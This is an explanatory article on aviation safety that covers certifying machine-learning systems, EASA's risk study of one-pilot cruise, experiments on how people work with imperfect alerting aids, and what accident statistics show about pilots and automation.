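Engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of a neural network's code, because the code only multiplies and adds. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and nobody wrote a requirement for each of them. Tests that exercise every line of code also lose most of their value, since a single image may exercise nearly all of it. The training images partly specify what the network should do, as written requirements do in ordinary software, so the network may fail in conditions they rarely show, such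 as wet runways at dusk.

More images don't solve the statistical problem. A video of one approach may contain thousands of frames, but they show the same runway in the same light and so provide little more evidence than a few separate pictures. Backup networks are also a weak safeguard, because two networks that learned from the same images may fail in the same situations.

EASA has been adapting its methods since its first AI roadmap in 2020. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that works with a person as a team (Level 2) and more autonomous AI (Level 3). The paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, test on data not used in training, and watch for unfamiliar inputs in service. In November 2025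 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation, NPA 2025-07, and planned to follow it with rules for particular fields.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint process for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The process is meant to do for learned systems some of what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It can make serious mistakes less likely, but it doesn't reduce the 3 billion hours needed to prove the failure rate.

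An imperfect learned system can still be acceptable on an aircraft if its mistakes have limited effects. The FAA gives the example of conventional software that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. The software may be very complex inside, but it can fail in only a few ways: by raising false alerts, giving misleading information or ceasing to predict. A manufacturer could similarly limit the effects of a runway-finding network's errors by comparing its output with satellite positioning and handing control to the pilots when the two disagree. The network could then be wrong far more often than once in a billion hours, provided that the comparison catches the errors and the pilots have time to respond.

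### EASA's study of one-pilot cruise

The numerical limits apply to equipment, not pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. A manufacturer's safety analysis may assume that pilots will correct a failure if they would recognise it and correcting it would not overload them. The 737 MAX crashes showed that this assumption can be wrong. In its guidance accompanying *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA says that crews make flying safer by judging changing situations, but also that crew performance and error are significant factors in most airliner accidents.

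EASA requires an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the old one. A manufacturer that wants automation to replace a pilot must therefore match the pilot's reliability, for which there is no agreed figure.

Manufacturers asked EASA to consider two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies during cruise while the other sleeps, so a long flight may need fewer pilots in total. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole way. EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both.

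*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares one-pilot cruise with normal operations in more than 20 situations, including engine failure, bad weather and a sick passenger. It draws on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flying and equipment failures. In the concept tested, the resting pilot was off duty for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

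#### Incapacitation

If the pilot at the controls collapses during one-pilot cruise, the autopilot can keep the aircraft flying while an alarm wakes the other pilot, but something has to detect the collapse first. In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 30 seconds to four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated.

Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cameras that track the eyelids may not work reliably with sunglasses or in changing light. A system that monitors for unusual control inputs may detect nothing for a long time, since a pilot in cruise often has no reason to touch the controls. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if a collapse is equally likely at any moment, they would discover it after seven and a half minutes on average,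 and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

The study puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. If this is a rate per flight hour, it is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic equipment failure. On an aircraft with only one pilot, automation would then have to prevent a crash in 99.9 percent of such cases to bring the risk down to that limit.

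Partial incapacitation seems to be much more common. In the survey, which had 6,300 respondents, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck caution in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025) that the survey did not define "subtle" incapacitation, so the answers probably include cases of excessive tiredness. The true rate could also be higher, because pilots can report only the cases they notice.

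#### Fatigue and waking up

In the A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during one-pilot cruise. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and pilots also reported being bored throughout. The second pilot is asleep during one-pilot cruise, and so can't talk to a drowsy colleague or notice their eyes closing.

Waking that person does not immediately restore a two-pilot crew, because sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. A procedure could require the newly woken pilot to wait before taking part in decisions, but most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty following such a rule. They thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to stand aside during an emergency.

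A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

Not all the experiments produced evidence against one-pilot cruise. In one, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted period of one-pilot cruise. However, the experiment had few participants. The resting pilot was also already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the worst case, a fire while one pilot was asleep.

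#### Cross-checks and ordinary needs

Pilots routinely check each other's actions and decisions to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone while the other rested chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. One case doesn't establish how common such errors are.

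Software can check predictable tasks, such as whether the pilot has entered a permitted altitude, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could check every decision. Pilots who check their own work may repeat the original mistake, so the error and the failed check can have a common cause.

The study also found a problem with toilet breaks. The pilot flying alone must stay seated with the belt fastened for the planned 150 minutes, but healthy pilots average only a little more than two hours between toilet visits.

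#### The verdict and the disagreement over it

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this conclusion for present cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. Vasile notes in *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* that the agency had already signalled the outcome in its 2025 safety plan.

The study did not prove that one-pilot cruise is less safe. Manufacturers argued that existing automation could support it with new equipment, procedures and training. Airbus's plans included better detection of pilot incapacitation, simpler cockpit tasks and more help with failures. But the researchers could not judge whether the new systems would work, because the manufacturers did not share the details.

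A supporter could also point out that European airlines already let one pilot nap in the cockpit while the other flies. These naps last at most 45 minutes, with another 20 minutes for recovery, and the sleeping pilot stays nearby. One-pilot cruise would leave one pilot in charge for much longer, and would make this a planned part of the flight rather than an occasional measure against tiredness. A good record with naps is therefore relevant evidence, but it doesn't prove that one-pilot cruise is safe.

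Besides the problem of detecting a collapse, pilots in the survey worried about loneliness, boredom and fatigue, and feared that one person could not handle take-off, landing or an emergency. The researchers also expected pilots to reject intrusive medical monitoring. Pilots want to keep their jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but neither motive is a reason to dismiss the gaps that the study found.

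The dispute affected how the researchers worked. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, describes the subject as very sensitive and reports growing attention from professional associations and unions. EASA asked the team to stop updating its website and kept the team away from public conferences. The team instead consulted mainly in private with groups including Airbus, Embraer, Dassault, airlines and pilots' associations.

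The savings are also likely to be small, which makes even a slight increase in the risk of losing an airliner hard to justify. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit under the present limits on pilots' working hours, while the new equipment and training would cost money. The savings could be larger if those limits changed so that airlines could use fewer pilots on long flights.

#### One pilot for the whole flight

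Some small aircraft, including a few business jets, already fly with one pilot. Rutten and colleagues explain that regulators accept this partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers, so at the same crash rate many more people would die.

American accident data from the 1980s show how much a second pilot can matter. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot landed safely. The comparison is rough, because the aircraft and flights differed, and a lone pilot who recovered may never have reported the problem.

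Some aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses. On a one-pilot airliner, such a system would also have to detect a collapse during take-off or landing almost immediately, choose a suitable airport, and cope with bad weather or other failures. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the airliner would have to be able to fly itself. The remaining pilot would mostly watch, but would occasionally have to make a difficult decision at short notice.

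A pilot on the ground could help, but the radio link would need protection against faults and attacks. This arrangement would save labour only if each ground pilot covered several flights, and then a fault or storm that affected many aircraft at once could leave too few pilots to help.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop and prove a "smart cockpit" on flights that still have two pilots. Its tools would monitor alertness and reduce workload. If a tool fails to detect that one pilot has fallen asleep, the other can take over.

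## Controlled experiments: people working with imperfect automation

Certification often depends on people to catch a machine's failures. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with diagnostic aids, which warn someone when they detect a problem. These aids can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

Researchers in this field use "reliability" to mean only accuracy, so a 60 percent reliable aid in these experiments is right 60 percent of the time. People sometimes do worse with a poor aid than with none, even though they still see the original information and are free to ignore the aid.

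### The 70 percent crossover

In 2007 the psychologists Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They concluded that an aid is worse than nothing if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. They said these comparisons came from 20 studies. In *Separation Management* (2012), a reanalysis for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues counted 16 studies that met the criteria.

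In every study, participants could see the raw information and knew that the aid could be wrong. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no clear difference. A few extreme cases scored 2 or −2. They fitted a straight line relating the score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77.

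These scores ignore how much an aid helped or hurt. Rein and colleagues instead used the effect size, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which is zero at a reliability of 0.65. That is close to the original figure, but the confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only 24 percent of the variation in the effects. In one visual search task, a 67 percent aid improved performance by about three standard deviations. In a drone simulation, a 64 percent aid made some results worse by up to 0.8.

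Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have found a crossover. The 70 percent figure is therefore a rough average for these experiments, and there are good reasons to expect a different threshold elsewhere.

One reason is the base rate, meaning how often the problem occurs. In one of the studies, an aid found only 40 percent of the targets but counted as 95 percent reliable, because targets were rare. An aid that never gave a warning would have scored about the same. Rein and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the FAA's Conflict Probe, software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above 0.72 when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly left alone, and below 0.39 when they counted none of them.

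The consequences of false alarms and misses matter too. An aid that is 60 percent reliable may be worth having if its errors are false alarms that a pilot can dismiss with a glance at a gauge, but not if they are missed engine fires. Workload also changes the threshold, because people can check a doubtful warning when they have time but may not when they are busy.

### Aids that are right 60 percent of the time

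Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, asked people to decide whether a signal was present, working either alone or with an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The 85 and 96 percent aids improved people's judgements, but the 60 percent aid did not.

Even an ideal user would gain little from the weakest aid. Guessing is right half the time if both answers are equally common, so a 60 percent aid adds only a little information. Psychologists measure the ability to tell a signal from its absence by a quantity called d′ (d-prime), which is zero for guessing. If the person and the aid make independent errors, the best possible combination of the two has

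d′ together = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²).

Suppose a person working alone is right 77 percent of the time (a d′ of 1.5). If they made perfect use of an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, their accuracy would rise to only about 79 percent. An 85 percent aid could raise it to 90 percent, and a 96 percent aid to 97 percent.

Bartlett and McCarley found that people tended to underuse the aid's advice. This made almost no difference to their performance when the aid's accuracy was close to guessing, but it lost them much of the potential benefit when the aid was good.

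A weak aid did more harm in a drone simulator. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had 39 student pilots fly a drone, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for equipment failures. One group had no aid, one had an alarm that was always right, and two had alarms that were 60 percent reliable. Over ten equipment failures, one of the unreliable alarms produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced one false alarm and three misses.

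| | No aid | Perfect alarm | 60%, mostly false alarms | 60%, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed, light workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, light workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures noticed, heavy workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, heavy workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Even the poor alarms made pilots faster when they had little else to do, but pilots who were busy inspecting a target did much worse with those alarms than pilots with no alarm. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot met only ten failures. In every group, the pilots largely maintained their performance on their main task, which was flying to the assigned targets and reporting on them.

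### Why false alarms and misses do different harm

The psychologist Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means attending to other things while it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance because people learn that a warning may mean nothing, while misses should weaken reliance because people learn that the alarm can stay silent when something is wrong.

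The drone pilots' eye movements largely fitted this account. When an alarm sounded during busy periods, pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges within 4 seconds, as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. Pilots with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds. But in quiet periods, the pilots who expected misses spent 19 percent of their time watching the gauges, compared with 13 percent for pilots with no alarm, even though the alarm was meant to free their attention.

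In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the difference with many more errors. Thirty-two students kept a cursor on a moving target while checking whether a hard-to-read gauge had left its safe range. In 80 trials, half with a real fault, one aid gave 32 false alarms and missed no faults, while another missed 32 faults and gave no false alarms. Both aids were right in 60 percent of trials.

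The two aids were equally informative. One was always right when silent and right 56 percent of the time when it sounded; for the other, these figures were reversed. But false alarms hurt performance on the gauge task more than misses did. Students with no aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3.03 and took 0.8 seconds to respond. Those whose aid gave false alarms had a d′ of 2.04 and took 1.9 seconds. Those whose aid missed events had a d′ of 2.61 and took 0.9 seconds, neither clearly different from having no aid.

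Students with the false-alarm aid also did worse at following the moving target, even when the aid was silent and they could safely ignore the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms interrupt people and are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to distrust the whole system, not just its warnings.

Designers often prefer false alarms anyway, because a miss usually costs more. If a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $100, the expected cost is lowest when the alarm sounds whenever the chance of a problem is above about one in 1,000. But this calculation holds only if people respond to the thousandth warning as readily as to the first.

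Rare dangers make this worse. Suppose an alarm detects 99 percent of dangers and sounds on 1 percent of safe occasions. If one occasion in 10,000 is dangerous, it gives about 100 false alarms for every true one. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that well over half the warnings from some air traffic control systems may be false. Hospitals have a similar problem called alert fatigue, which Ray and Wilson (2026) define as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant.

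Wickens and Colcombe's experiments support a moderate bias towards false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. The aid was right 75 percent of the time in both experiments, but it made ten false alarms and ten misses in one, and 16 false alarms and four misses in the other. Pilots complied less readily with the aid that made more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe had expected that slower responses might improve accuracy, because a pilot who waits sees more of the other aircraft's path. Waiting would not help with a fault that needs an immediate response.

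Wickens and Colcombe also tried an alarm with a middle level, meaning "maybe". They found no overall benefit, even though such an alarm, like a machine that reports its confidence, should help people decide what needs attention. It sped up responses when the tracking was easy but slowed them when it was hard.

### When automation is usually right

Improving the machine creates another problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the work they can and leave the rest to people. In an automated plant, the rest is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

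People are poor at monitoring something that rarely changes, and their attention fades within about half an hour. They also lose skills they don't use. When the automation fails, they have to take over in an abnormal situation, perhaps without knowing what the system has been doing, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but people can't use them to rehearse failures the designers did not foresee.

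Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog about running software systems, adds that the automated part sets the pace when people and computers work together. A person who once worked at a comfortable speed then has to keep up with the machine.

Experiments support the concern about attention. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. When the automation performed steadily, people caught about a third of the failures it missed. When it alternated between good and poor performance every ten minutes, they caught about four-fifths. Monitoring a system less closely because it has usually been right is called automation complacency. The effect disappeared when the volunteers had only the engines to watch, which suggests that they had been shifting their attention to the other tasks, not simply getting lazy.

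Monitoring less is sensible up to a point, and the economic model of human effort predicts that people will do so. It becomes dangerous when a rare failure would be severe enough to justify checks that almost always find nothing.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. For events the aid failed to mention, students who had the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about 65 percent of responses followed the aid, even though the students knew that the instruments were always correct.

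### Reliability that declines unnoticed

An aid can also get worse without any warning, for example after its working conditions change. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how large a decline has to be before people notice. Sixty participants inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right 75 or 90 percent of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked the aid's answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become worse.

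After 20 screens, the aid would have had to lose about 16 to 18 percentage points before half the participants reported a decline, an extrapolation beyond the drops tested. After 100 screens, the drop needed was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75 percent and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90 percent.

It might seem that people notice problems more easily in a poorer aid, but they were also readier to report problems that did not exist. From the coefficients that Tan and colleagues publish, a typical participant's chance of reporting a decline within 100 screens can be calculated:

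| Actual change in reliability | Starting at 75% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5-point fall | 68% | 55% |
| 10-point fall | 91% | 94% |

The false reports suggest that people who started with the better aid were more cautious about reporting a decline, not worse at detecting one. A five-point fall should be easier to see in the better aid, where errors rise by half, from 10 to 15 per 100 screens, than in the worse aid, where they rise by a fifth, from 25 to 30.

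These participants were looking for a decline and saw the aid make errors every few minutes. Suppose a system deteriorates from one failure in 10,000 uses to one in 1,000. A person who then uses it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, even though it now fails ten times as often. Tan and colleagues recommend showing users a summary of the aid's past performance. For very rare failures, that summary would need to combine records from many users.

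### Pilots' hand-flying and reasoning

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what happens to the skills that automation replaces. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging about 17,800 flight hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out delegated tasks but did not point out mistakes.

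The pilots could still fly by hand. During arrivals with the autopilot and the flight director (which shows what control movements to make) turned off, they left the assigned course once in 48 tries. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 5 times in 48, compared with once in 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They controlled the aircraft less well when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots 12 times in 32. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off.

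Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as navigating and recognizing failures, than with hand-flying itself. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to keep track of their position and remember each navigation step. They missed an assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument failures. In one, blocked sensors made every airspeed reading wrong, a fault similar to the one that began the Air France 447 accident.

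Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build and keep updating a mental picture of the flight, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, and 7 percent of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Their performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while using automation.

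The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much skill they had lost or prove that automation caused the loss. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer makes forgetting a plausible explanation. After four months without flying, their pilots had kept most of their control skills but had lost much of their ability to remember procedures and recognise problems.

Some lost skills matter more than others. None of the 16 pilots still practised navigating by radio beacons alone, which may be acceptable if map displays and their backups almost never fail together. Losing the ability to recognise a false instrument reading is less acceptable, because a pilot may need that skill to discover that the automation has failed.

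### Does more automation make rare failures worse?

Some researchers argue that more automation improves ordinary performance but makes failures harder to handle. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim with their earlier analysis of 18 studies. They found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine work, but people knew less about what was happening and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the automation moved from presenting information to choosing actions.

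Most of these studies used simple laboratory tasks and few professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested experienced operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and one measure of their awareness improved. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also by Jamieson and Skraaning, questions whether ranking systems by their level of automation helps designers.

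Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck open, while the automation guiding the operators kept working. More help from a working system could well improve the response to a broken valve. They also object that the study had few crews and did not measure routine performance, and they point out that the operators reported feeling less involved as automation increased.

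The objection about the valve is convincing, but so is the criticism that student experiments may not apply to trained crews. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Both kinds of failure matter in a cockpit, where automation that helps a crew deal with an engine failure may leave the same crew less prepared when the automation itself fails.

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, more automation may still save lives. Suppose it reduces fatal pilot errors in normal flying from two to one per 10 million flights, but raises the chance of a crash after an automation failure from 5 to 10 percent. If the automation fails once in 100,000 flights, these failures cause ten crashes per 10 million flights instead of five, which outweighs the one fatal error prevented. If it fails less than once in 500,000 flights, the change reduces total crashes.

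### From the laboratory to the cockpit

The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment met 32 automation errors in 40 minutes, while a pilot who flies 20,000 hours has only about a 0.2 percent chance of meeting a failure that occurs once in 10 million hours. Experiments with frequent failures can show how people divide their attention and which kinds of error disrupt them, but not how often a crew would mishandle a failure it had never seen and did not expect.

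Researchers can properly surprise each participant only once, which makes the first failure hard to study. If four of 16 pilots mishandled it, the estimated rate would be 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 52 percent. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they are probably more alert than they would be in the sixth hour of an ordinary flight. Experiments with students are biased the other way, toward worse performance, because students don't have a pilot's drills to fall back on.

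The evidence about false alarms should apply more directly to real cockpits, because false alarms can be common even when the danger is rare. A crew may hear an alarm often enough to stop believing it without ever facing the emergency it is meant to detect.

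## Accident records: what pilots and automation cause and prevent

Accident records cover tens of millions of flights a year, far more than any simulator experiment could. But they mostly omit accidents that a pilot or a machine prevented.

### Why the counts for 2025 differ

Fatal accidents have become rarer. IATA's five-year average fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. In Boeing's figures for larger jets, the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent and the rate of all accidents by 35 percent between the last two decades.

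The counts for the same year differ because each organisation covers different aircraft and events. The table also includes figures from Airbus' yearly review, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*.

| 2025 | IATA | Boeing | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | Jets over 27.2 tonnes, except Soviet, Russian and Chinese types | Most jets with more than 40 seats, and cargo versions |
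| Flights | 38.7 million | 33.1 million | 35.2 million |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Deaths on board | 394 | 67 | 67 |

Airbus's review describes four fatal accidents but counts only three, because it leaves out the unclassified Air India crash, as Boeing does. IATA counts 394 deaths on board, including 241 in that crash and 86 on turboprops, which neither manufacturer covers. Including the Air India crash would raise Boeing's rate from 0.09 to 0.12.

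The manufacturers also exclude deliberate crashes. This made no difference in 2025, but it matters when comparing pilots with machines, because it leaves out some deaths that pilots caused. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot flew an Airbus A320 into a mountainside and killed 150 people. Airbus's definition of an accident excludes that crash.

Even equal totals can include different accidents. Boeing and IATA each counted 36 jet accidents in 2025, but only IATA's list includes the Air India accident. Boeing and Airbus each counted six hull losses, meaning aircraft damaged beyond economic repair. Boeing's six include a 46-year-old 727 in Colombia, while Airbus's include an ERJ-145, a regional jet that Boeing doesn't cover.

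IATA's rules also hide some of the improvement over time. An event can count as an accident if it causes more than $1 million in damage, and IATA hasn't adjusted that amount for inflation since 2005. Some damage that would have been too minor to count then therefore counts now.

### Where the pilot-error share comes from

People often say that pilots cause 70 to 80 percent of accidents. Business Jet Traveler's *Are Two Pilots Safer Than One?* puts the figure above 80 percent for general aviation, which covers private flying, training and most business flying, but gives no source. The general aviation figure is weak evidence about airliners with two professional pilots, because nearly 90 percent of the 217,000 general aviation aircraft registered in the United States fly with one pilot, and owners who fly themselves have proportionally more accidents than professional pilots flying the same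 type alone.

Another common source is a 2000 report for the FAA by the psychologists Shappell and Wiegmann, who wrote that human error had played a part in 70 to 80 percent of civil and military aviation accidents. Human error includes mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers, and it may play a part in an accident without being its main cause.

Boeing's summaries of airliner accidents used to list primary causes. Among hull losses from 1996 to 2005 with a known cause, investigators named the flight crew as the primary cause in 55 percent and the aircraft in 17 percent.

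These percentages depend on how investigators choose a cause. Suppose a sensor fails, the autopilot disconnects, and the crew loses control. The accident would not have happened without the sensor fault, but the crew might have prevented it by responding better. Because the crew acted last, investigators can easily identify its mistake as the cause, even if a better design would have spared the crew the problem.

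Boeing's current summary sorts accidents by what happened, such as a runway excursion or a loss of control, instead of by who was responsible. Assigning these categories still requires judgement. Government and industry experts put one of the two 737 MAX crashes under system failure and the other under loss of control, although the same automated system played a central part in both.

Automation can also contribute to accidents that look like simple pilot error. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports on an American safety committee's review of accidents in which pilots flew aircraft that were still under control into the ground, water or an obstacle. General aviation has about 40 of these accidents a year, and roughly half are fatal.

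The committee found that automation contributed to some of the accidents. An autopilot can hold altitude while ice builds up on the wings or a sensor gives false readings, so the pilot may not notice the problem until late. An investigator could blame the pilot for not monitoring the aircraft or the autopilot for masking the problem. But the committee also credited better cockpit technology with reducing these accidents. In 11 of the 41 cases it studied, a pilot flying by sight continued into conditions that required instruments. All 11 accidents were fatal, though six of the pilots held instrument ratings.

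The share of accidents caused by pilot error can rise even when pilots don't get worse. Suppose pilots cause 60 accidents and mechanical failures cause 40. If engineers prevent 30 of the mechanical accidents, the pilots' share rises from 60 to 86 percent, although pilots still cause 60 accidents and flying is safer.

### The failures that pilots absorb

Replacing pilots with automation would change the number of accidents by

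accidents from failures that pilots now handle but the automation would not + accidents from the automation's own mistakes − accidents that pilots now cause.

The share of accidents attributed to pilot error describes only the last of these terms. Even if pilots cause 80 percent of accidents, replacing them could make flying more dangerous, because they also prevent accidents that never appear in the statistics.

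*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., 2019), a NASA report, estimates how often pilots deal with failures. It covers a decade of jet travel, about 244 million flights, and assumes that human error caused 80 percent of the accidents, or about 310. An earlier study by government and industry had found that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, which would be about 49 million. By these estimates, crews handled malfunctions on about 157,000 flights for every accident attributed to human error.

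Many of the malfunctions were probably minor, and the flights might have ended safely if nobody had responded, so 49 million isn't a count of accidents that pilots prevented. But on these figures, if more than one in 157,000 of those flights would have had an accident without a crew, removing the crew would have caused more accidents than it prevented.

The threshold is stricter for fatal accidents. At IATA's current average, there are ten fatal accidents in 56 million flights. If pilots cause eight of them and 20 percent of flights have a malfunction, the automation would have to handle 11.2 million malfunctions with fewer than eight fatal failures. That is less than one fatal failure per 1.4 million malfunctions, even if the automation never makes a fatal mistake on the other flights.

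A supporter of automation can reply that a new aircraft could handle many malfunctions without a pilot. Computers already control fuel flow and power in modern engines more consistently than a person could, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. Dietrich, a consultant quoted by the site, argues that automating every task within a function is generally safer because it reduces errors in how people and machines interact. NASA's figures are therefore strong evidence against removing pilots from existing aircraft, but weaker evidence about aircraft designed to fly without them.

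Holbrook and colleagues also interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers and examined incident reports and flight data to find out how people keep flights safe. Successful interventions are hard to count. If a pilot slows down early to avoid a storm, the flight is ordinary, and nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. Boeing says it is also putting more resources into studying flights that end safely.

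### Airbus's comparison by aircraft generation

Some automation leaves pilots in place but limits what they can do. Airbus divides jets into four generations, and the newest two account for nearly all current flying. Generation 3, introduced in 1980, has electronic displays and computers that help with navigation. Generation 4, introduced in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. The computers also provide flight envelope protection, which normally stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply.

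| Rate per million flights, average for the ten years to 2025 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal accidents, excluding those that killed only people on the ground | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Hull losses | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal losses of control in flight | 0.06 | 0 |

Airbus also reports that the fatal loss-of-control rate is 91 percent lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. That figure is based on averages since 1958, not over the last ten years.

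Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in fatal accidents. If each generation averaged 15 million flights a year over the decade, the rates correspond to about 21 fatal accidents in generation 3 and six in generation 4. But a single accident would noticeably change the generation 4 rate. Including the Air India crash, which involved a generation 4 Boeing 787, would raise it from 0.04 to about 0.05.

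#### Other explanations for the difference

Older aircraft can have accidents for reasons unrelated to flight envelope protection. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. Two were cargo jets more than 30 years old. One lost an engine during take-off, and the other veered off the runway and hit a vehicle. The third collided with a helicopter. None was the kind of loss of control that envelope protection should prevent, yet all three widened the gap between the generations.

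Accident rates also differ between airlines. In 2025, IATA members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09, a larger ratio than that between the fatal accident rates of different aircraft generations. Over five years, African airlines averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines averaged 0.18. If airlines with better training and airports also tend to have newer aircraft, some of the apparent benefit of newer aircraft comes from how and where airlines fly them. Airbus attributes part of the long-term improvement to training, regulation and safety culture, but its comparison of generations doesn't adjust for them.

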